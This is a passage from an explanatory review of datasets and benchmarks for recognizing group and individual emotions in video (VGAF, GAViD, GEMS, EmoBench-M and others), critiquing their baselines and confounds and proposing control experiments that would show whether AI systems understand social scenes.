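The researchers deliberately trained the system to notice faces in whole frames, using artificial videos in which three to nine emotional faces moved across an unrelated background. In real clips, the scene alone might be enough to predict the label, since parties usually get positive labels and protests negative ones. But a version trained only on the artificial videos, where the background was no help, scored 54.23% on the real test clips. The most common label in VGAF's training set accounts for only 35% of clips. Adding the artificial videos to the real ones raised accuracy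 on a separate set of clips from 73.62% to 75.98% with five frames, and from 74.15% to 79.24% with 75 frames.

The system therefore probably uses both the faces and the scene. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by blurring every face in the test clips, then restoring the faces and blurring everything else. Using the scene is reasonable if the goal is to predict what observers say, because observers use it too. It becomes a problem when the group's mood doesn't fit the setting, as at a tense wedding.

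Scene cues help much less in Prabhu and colleagues' recordings, because the background of a video call hardly changes in 40 minutes. A system that tracks changes in the ratings has to get its information from the people, so a CCC of 0.5 on the calls is better evidence that a system can recognize a group's sentiment than 75% accuracy on VGAF.

A newer collection makes the role of the scene explicit. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GAViD*, cut 321 YouTube videos into five-second clips and kept 5,091 of them. Three annotators labelled each clip, and a fourth broke ties. A multimodal model wrote a short description of each scene, which the annotators checked. The researchers' own system combines the video, the sound and this description. These are its results on the 1,046 test clips, with two general video models for comparison:

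| System | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' system | Video, sound and description | 63.20% |
| Kumar and colleagues' system | Video and sound | 59.53% |
| Kumar and colleagues' system | Video and description | 59.13% |
| Kumar and colleagues' system | Sound and description | 58.29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Video and sound | 54.82% |
| Video-GPT | Video and sound | 51.92% |

Of all the clips, 2,600 (51%) are positive. If the test set has the same mix, a program that always answered "positive" would score within 4 points of LLaVA-NeXT and 1 point of Video-GPT. Both of these general models are older open models, and the strongest current models might do much better. The researchers' system scored about 12 points above the always-positive baseline, and it reached 66.21% when they trained it on more clips.

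The description raised accuracy by 3.7 points, but it may contain more than the setting. One describes a boss scolding an employee, which almost reveals the label. People also checked the descriptions, so a system working alone on new video might benefit less. The test also has fewer independent examples than its 1,046 clips suggest. The clips probably come from about 65 videos, each of which can supply up to 35, and clips of the same party are likely to share a label.

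The 63% on GAViD does not mean that systems have got worse since the 2023 competition, because the clips and the mix of labels are different. Progress since then is clearer in the data, which now include scene descriptions, labels for what people are doing and how they treat one another, ratings that follow a group through a whole discussion, and labels for individual members.

### Labelling members and group together

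Kataria, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *GEMS*, labelled the VGAF clips at several levels. For each visible person in each frame, they recorded an emotion, valence and arousal. They also labelled the group's emotion, the type of situation (such as a funeral, a quarrel or a celebration) and the emotions that go with the situation. The levels can differ, since not every guest at a happy birthday party looks happy all the time.

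Annotators agreed more about the group's emotion (kappa = 0.80) than about individuals' emotions (kappa = 0.63). Averaging can explain the difference, since errors about single faces partly cancel out. The scene can too, because it may make the group's emotion obvious even when one person's face is hard to read.

Machine suggestions may have raised both figures. Software first guessed the individual and group labels, and annotators then corrected them. In a trial on 100 videos, 67.2% of frames needed correction. Annotators who start from the same suggestion will agree more often than those who label from scratch. If the software calculated its group label from the faces, its suggestions would also bias the labels towards the bottom-up view.

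The accompanying model is weak evidence for either view. It combines features of the detected faces with a multimodal model's description of the scene, then processes the result with an attention module. It chose the right group emotion from nine categories 55.32% of the time. A version using only faces scored 9.75%, and a version with both faces and the description but no attention module scored 9.46%. Guessing would give 11%, so both reduced versions had failed to learn the task, and comparing them with the full model cannot show how much the scene contributed. The other scores are just as erratic. For the group's valence, the faces-only version had a CCC of 0.512 and the full model only 0.095.

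The labels are more useful than the model because anyone with the data could use them to test how well the average of the members' valences predicts the group's valence, and how much knowing the situation improves the prediction. They could also check how often the situation alone gives the right group label. If a rule such as "celebrations are positive, quarrels are negative" were right for three quarters of the clips, a score of 75% would be very weak evidence that a system can read people.

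Recognizing each person's emotion is also difficult. The model identified individuals' emotions only 26.62% of the time, and in *EmoTrans*, general multimodal models did much worse on clips with several people than on clips with one. Averaging the emotions predicted for each member would still leave any errors that the predictions share.

### Data that would separate the views

Observers' labels leave out what the members feel. For *GroupAffect-4*, Seikavandi, Modica and colleagues (2026) recorded ten groups of four people who solved a problem, negotiated, developed ideas and played a game about sharing money. At set points in each task, the participants rated their own valence and arousal from 1 to 9, so nobody has to guess their feelings from their faces. However, the dataset does not yet include the video, and the researchers do not report a rating of the group's mood.

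The results illustrate why similar moods don't prove that a group shares one. Valence dropped sharply during the negotiation. The members may have caught the bad mood from one another, or each may have disliked negotiating. Every group did the tasks in the same order, so fatigue could also have caused some of the drop.

A dataset that could separate the two views would need at least these ratings for every window:

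- each member's own report of how they feel;
- a rating of each member's displayed valence by people who see only that member;
- a rating of the group by different people who see and hear everyone.

Using separate raters is important. Someone who has just scored four faces may give the group their average for the sake of consistency.

Researchers could then try to predict the group rating, G:

G = a + b × M + c × S + d × R

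A model fitted to data could predict a group's sentiment from three measures of its members' expressions: their average displayed valence, how much they differ, and how closely they move together. If the average alone predicted raters' judgments of the group as closely as two sets of raters agree with each other, it would be enough. If the other two measures improved predictions for new groups, the group's sentiment would depend on relations between members but could still be computed from their expressions. If all three measures left a large part of the sentiment unexplained, and the scene or the group's history explained it, expressions would not be enough.

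The claim that a group's mood acts back on its members needs a second test, which predicts one member's next rating, v′:

v′ = a + b × v + c × O + d × G

Here v is the member's current rating and O is the average of the others' ratings. If c is above zero and d is zero, people may be influencing one another, but a separate group mood adds nothing. If d is above zero, the group rating contains information about the member's future rating that the individual ratings lack. The number of groups matters more for this test than the number of windows. Seikavandi and colleagues concluded that they would need more than 20 groups even to predict how equally members share the talking time.

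Shared events would still complicate this test, since bad news can lower the group rating a moment before it lowers Chloe's own. An experiment using video calls could get around that, because software can control what each person sees and hears. Researchers could give some groups a normal call, while in other groups everyone hears the same conversation but sees only still photographs of the other members. If Chloe's mood moved towards the others' only when she could see their faces live, the change would have to come from them and not just from the news.

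## What emotion benchmarks show about AI social understanding

A system could label every face in the meeting clip correctly and still miss most of what happened. It would report that Ana went from happy to neutral, but it might not connect that change to Dev's sheet of figures, or her earlier smile to something Ben said. People who understand the social situation can usually make those connections and often guess what Ana will do next.

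Someone might use a high score on an emotion benchmark to support any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim about the system | What it would mean for Ana | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It matches observers' labels | It answers "happiness, then neutral", as annotators did | A score well above simple baselines, compared with people's score on the same clips |
| It uses the right cues | It answers from her face, not from the look of the room | A score that drops when researchers hide her face |
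| It follows change | It can tell her fading smile from the same clip played backwards | A score that drops when researchers change the order of the frames |
| It knows what people feel | It can tell that the figures annoyed her | Evidence about her feelings that does not come from her face |

Most emotion benchmarks test only whether a system's labels match those of observers. A classifier that calls a face happy because the teeth are showing can pass that test and still fail other tests of social understanding.

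### Predicting how people rate social scenes

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models with people on 250 three-second videos of everyday interactions. At least ten people rated each video on valence, arousal and six scales covering the scene and the action, such as how large the space was, how close people stood, and whether they faced each other, communicated or acted together.

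The researchers recorded each model's internal activations as it processed a video, instead of asking it questions. They then fitted a linear regression on 200 videos to predict the human ratings from those activations, and tested it on the other 50. A model's score is the correlation between the predicted ratings and people's average ratings. The method measures whether the activations contain the information behind the ratings in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

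Of the models, 348 processed images and eight processed video. The rest were language models, which cannot see, so 150 people watched the videos and described the actions and interactions in one sentence each. Every video received at least five captions. These are the scores of four models from the study's list of the best 30:

| Model | Input | Valence | Arousal | Acting together | Facing each other |
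|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Captions | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.678 | 0.537 |
| GPT-2 | Captions | 0.749 | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.326 |
| CLIP (large) | Frames | 0.718 | 0.392 | 0.319 | 0.781 |
| DeiT-3 (large) | Frames | 0.629 | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.628 |

A language model scored best on all the social and action ratings, including valence and arousal. Image models scored best on scene size, the distance between people and whether they faced each other.

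The lead on valence is small. With only 50 test videos, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.83, so CLIP may be as good as MPNet. The gap on arousal is much larger. Video models also did better than image models on arousal, on average, possibly because arousal depends partly on how fast people move, which is hard to see in a photograph.

Garcia and colleagues averaged the numbers each image model produced for seven frames of each video. Using a single frame, or keeping all seven frames separate, gave almost identical results. This is weak evidence that movement is unimportant to the ratings, because each model processed its frames one at a time, and a regression fitted on 200 videos has little chance of learning how thousands of numbers change from frame to frame.

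### What the captions supply

Someone who writes "a father comforts his crying daughter" has already watched the video and recognised the relationship, the action and the emotion. The language model only needs to have learned which ratings tend to go with words like "comforts" and "crying". Its high score is good evidence that a person's description contains what other people respond to in a scene, but not that the model could get that information from the video.

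The instructions may also have helped. Garcia and colleagues point out that the request for "actions and interactions" may have led people to include social content in the captions that they would otherwise have left out.

The researchers also altered the captions to find out which parts mattered. Hiding the nouns lowered the scores for most ratings, including valence and arousal, and so did hiding the verbs. But shuffling the words made no significant difference to valence, arousal or most of the other ratings. Shuffling can turn "the boy hits the man" into "the man hits the boy", and a person would want to know which was true before judging the situation. A language model can evidently predict the ratings fairly well without information about who did what to whom, so it resembles a video model that ignores the order of its frames.

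Four people also watched the videos in a brain scanner, and the researchers tried to predict their brain activity from the same models. Video models did best in several areas that respond to movement, bodies and interactions. Language models, which had best predicted what people reported, were not the best in any area. Even the better models had correlations of only about 0.3 in the frontmost of the social areas.

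The study's language models included GPT-2 and older systems that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. None of the models tested was a modern chatbot, and none watched a video and answered a question about it. The results therefore can't show how well current multimodal models understand social scenes.

### Training video models on human judgments

In the earlier of two follow-up studies using the same 250 videos, *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (Garcia and Isik, 2025), people saw three videos at a time and picked the odd one out. Caption-based models accounted for 17.0% of the variation in how similar people judged the videos to be, image models 13.4% and video models 12.7%. The practical maximum was about 25%, because people disagree with one another. Of the scales on which people had rated the videos, intimacy predicted the similarity judgments best, but mostly because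 some videos had children in them. A model could match this pattern by detecting children, without recognising intimacy.

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, then used 49,484 such judgments to train vision models. If people picked video C as the odd one out among A, B and C, the software computed

L = max(0, d(A,B) − d(A,C) + 0.2)

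where d is the distance between the model's summaries of two videos. Suppose A and B are 0.5 apart and A and C are 0.6 apart. The loss is 0.1, and training adjusts the model until C is at least 0.2 further from A than B is. A second loss compared the model's distances with people's judgments over a larger set of videos.

The video model V-JEPA 2.1 accounted for 5.8% of the variation in human judgments before it was trained on such judgments and 16.5% afterwards. The best caption-based model reached 13.4%, and the practical maximum in this test was 21.3%. V-JEPA 2.1 reached only 12.3% when it was trained to imitate the caption-based model instead of people, so it learned something from the human judgments that the captions did not supply.

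Garcia and Isik also tested the trained model on animations of two geometric shapes that interact as if they were people. With a simple classifier fitted on 400 animations, the model classified 81% of 100 new ones correctly. The untrained model got 55% with the same method, and people agree about 83% of the time. The animations contain no faces, no bodies and almost no background, so the model must have used the positions or movements of the shapes. Testing it on one frame of each animation would show how much of its accuracy depends on movement.

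Even so, training on human judgments mainly makes a model better at predicting human judgments. These judgments came from 245 people in an American university's participant pool, with an average age of 19.5, so the model may have learned the social assumptions of American students.

### EmoBench-M

EmoBench-M, first published in 2025, tests multimodal models directly on 13 kinds of task. In some, the model identifies the emotion in a song, a spoken sentence or a conversation. Others involve humour, sarcasm and the reasons for laughter. According to Wu and colleagues, the benchmark has 5,646 samples with video, sound and text. Most answers are multiple choice, but some are free text. Gemini 3.0 Pro has scored 70.5 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 has scored 66.5. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

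An average over such different tasks can hide large differences in a model's performance, so the scores for separate tasks are more informative than the total. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 80 on eight tasks that it can solve from the words and 55 on five that require it to read faces. Its average is 70.4, almost the same as that of a model that scores 70 on everything.

Sound and speech could account for much of a high score on EmoBench-M. The benchmark takes its samples from existing collections, including MELD, which consists of scenes from the television series *Friends*, and RAVDESS, in which actors say and sing two fixed sentences with different emotions. A model can often work out the emotion in a *Friends* scene from the dialogue. In RAVDESS the words don't help, but the emotion is present in both the voice and the face, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the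 face. The four-point gap between the two models may also have little to do with understanding. In *EmoTrans*, the Gemini models received sound and GPT-5.4 did not, and a similar difference in EmoBench-M would favour Gemini on the tasks about songs and speech.

The benchmark's baseline picks answers at random, which is often easier to beat than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. In MELD's own test set, a program that always answers "neutral" would be right about 48% of the time.

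The first models tested on the benchmark reportedly did much worse than people. Whether a score of 70.5 closes that gap depends on how well people do on the same questions with the same input. People can't be expected to score 100, because MELD's annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43.

Newer benchmarks test more than whether a model can label an emotion. *MME-Emotion*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, also tests whether models can identify what triggered an emotion. This is closer to social understanding, but a model may guess a plausible trigger from the dialogue. High marks for explanations can also be misleading, since models in *EmoTrans* earned them while often naming the wrong emotions.

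### Film dialogues

*Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese films to separate what pictures and words contribute to emotion recognition. The researchers took one two-person conversation from each of 15 films, 149 lines in all. For each line, 36 people saw the dialogue so far and three stills, without sound. They chose up to three of 16 emotions for the speaker and up to three for the listener. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4-vision, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which date from 2023 and 2024.

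There were no correct answers, so Zhou and colleagues turned people's choices into a probability for each emotion on each line, and computed the rank correlation between the human and model probabilities. They tested GPT-4-vision with the stills alone, the text alone, and both.

The last column below is an estimate of what a program would score if it ignored the conversation and gave the same answer every time, using the average frequency with which people chose each emotion. Such a program still gets a positive correlation because some emotions are more common than others. Its score is approximately

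r = √(B / (B + W))

where B is how much the emotions differ in average frequency (a variance), and W is the average variance of each emotion from line to line. For speakers' basic emotions, the study's averages give B = 0.0006 and W = 0.0121, so r is about 0.22.

| What GPT-4-vision judged | Stills only | Text only | Both | Same answer every time (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, 4 basic emotions | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
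| Speaker, 12 complex emotions | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Listener, 4 basic emotions | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Listener, 12 complex emotions | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

With the stills alone, GPT-4-vision scored about as well as the estimate for a program that never looks at them. The comparison is rough, because the estimate uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, and the program, unlike GPT-4-vision, knows in advance how often people choose each emotion. But the comparison makes the stills-only scores very weak evidence that the model could read faces. For listeners' complex emotions, even the best score is only slightly above the estimate.

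Text helped much more. Adding the stills to the text raised the correlation for speakers' complex emotions from 0.41 to 0.48, the only statistically significant improvement over text alone in the table. This is reasonable evidence that the stills helped, although the test treats the 12 probabilities for each line as independent when they are not.

The paper concludes that pictures somewhat hinder the recognition of basic emotions, which seems inconsistent with a correlation that rose from 0.42 to 0.48. The conclusion seems to rest on a different comparison, between the average probabilities that the model and people gave each emotion over all 149 lines. With text alone, the model's averages did not differ significantly from people's for any of the four basic emotions. With text and stills, they differed for two. The correlations are better evidence, because a model can match people's average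 for anger while assigning anger to the wrong lines.

People agreed with one another much more than GPT-4-vision agreed with them. The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 for its 36 participants. If the calculation treats each participant as a rater, two people's answers correlate at about 0.58 on average, and one person's answers correlate at about 0.75 with the average of the other 35. GPT-4-vision's correlation with people's answers never exceeded 0.48.

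Some of these films are famous, including *Infernal Affairs* and *Let the Bullets Fly*, and the models' training data may have included their scripts, reviews and plot summaries. Zhou and colleagues replaced the characters' names with codes and told the models to clear their memories of the films. The codes help, but a model can also recognise a film from a line of dialogue or an actor's face. The instruction probably has little effect, since a prompt cannot remove what a model learned in training. The participants may have seen the films too.

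The researchers could estimate the effect by asking each model to name the film and supply the next line, then comparing its scores on films it does and doesn't recognise. A better solution is to film new conversations after the models finish training. The same concern applies to the *Friends* scenes in EmoBench-M.

### Controls that a sound test needs

Each of these controls exposes a specific way in which a score can mislead:

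| Control | What researchers do | The failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Score a program that always gives the most common answer | The score comes from uneven labels |
| Single frame | Show the system one frame of each clip | The questions do not require video |
| Shuffled frames | Show the same frames in random order | The system ignores the order of events, or the questions do not depend on it |
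| Text only | Give the system a transcript without pictures or sound | The words give away the answer |
| Muted sound | Remove the soundtrack and any subtitles | The voice or the words give away the answer |
| Masked faces | Blur the faces and leave the rest | The system guesses from the setting or the body |
| Human ceiling | Give new people the same questions and the same input | The questions have no clear answer, or people need evidence that the system never received |
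| Per-person scoring | Score every person in a clip separately | The system assigns one person's emotion to another |
| Self-report | Ask the people on screen what they felt | The labels record what observers guessed |

To find out which cues a system can use, researchers need to test each cue by itself, not only remove one at a time. Suppose Ana laughs and says "That's wonderful". A system that can use both the laugh and the words will recognize her emotion equally well from the full clip, the muted clip or the transcript. Researchers who ran only the muted test would wrongly conclude that the words don't matter.

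Blurring may also lower a score just because the video no longer resembles the system's training data, as may have happened to the specialist models with shuffled frames. Blurring something irrelevant, such as a patch of wall the same size as the face, would help check for this. If the score drops just as much, the blur itself probably caused the drop.

Per-person scores should be compared with the score a system would get by always reporting no change. In a meeting of four where only Ana's expression changes, such a system is right about three of the four people. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for people whose emotions changed and those whose emotions didn't.

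A test must also specify whose emotion it measures. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scores expressed and evoked emotion separately for valence, arousal and dominance. Evoked emotion is the viewer's reaction, so a test of what the person on screen feels would need a third rating from that person.

Self-report is the only control on the list that tests whether a system knows what people feel, though people's reports can be wrong. Researchers can supplement it with staged events like those Wang and Zhou suggest, such as giving some participants bad news and others neutral news. A system that knows what people feel should be able to tell the two groups apart even when everyone tries to keep a straight face.

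### What would settle the question

One experiment could test all four claims. After the models' training had ended, researchers would film small groups doing unscripted tasks. Participants would rate their own feelings, and observers would label the emotion each person displayed. The researchers would then make several versions of each clip, following the table of controls, and give every version to the models and to new groups of people.

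The important comparison is how much each system loses when a cue disappears. These invented results show why:

| | Full clip | Faces masked | Transcript only | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| System A | 75% | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| System B | 68% | 50% | 46% | 55% |

On an ordinary leaderboard, System A would match people and System B would score lower. But A's score barely changes whatever the researchers remove, so it may be using a pattern in the questions or a cue present in every version of the clip. System B loses 18 points without faces, 22 with only the transcript and 13 with only one frame, while people lose 20, 25 and 15. System B therefore seems to depend on the same evidence as people, and is the better candidate for social understanding despite its lower score.

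The experiment would need many clips. If masking the faces changes whether a system's answer is right on 20% of clips, the standard error of the difference between its masked and unmasked scores is about √(0.2 / n) for n clips. That is 6 percentage points with 50 clips and 1.4 with 1,000, so a test with 50 clips could easily miss a real drop of 5 points.

To test claims about feelings, researchers would compare the system's answers with the participants' own reports. Suppose observers' labels match the reports 50% of the time. A system that agrees with observers on 80% of clips and with the reports on 48% has learned to predict observers' labels. If it instead matched the reports on 60% of clips of new people, it would be detecting something that observers miss.

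The recordings also allow a test that needs no emotion labels. Researchers could stop the meeting video just after Dev produces the figures, ask a system to predict whether Ana will question them, accept them or change the subject, and check the prediction against the rest of the recording. They could compare the system's accuracy with that of Ana's colleagues, strangers and a program that always chooses the most common response. If the system beat the strangers using silent video, but lost that advantage when researchers masked the faces, it would be using people's expressions to anticipate what they do.
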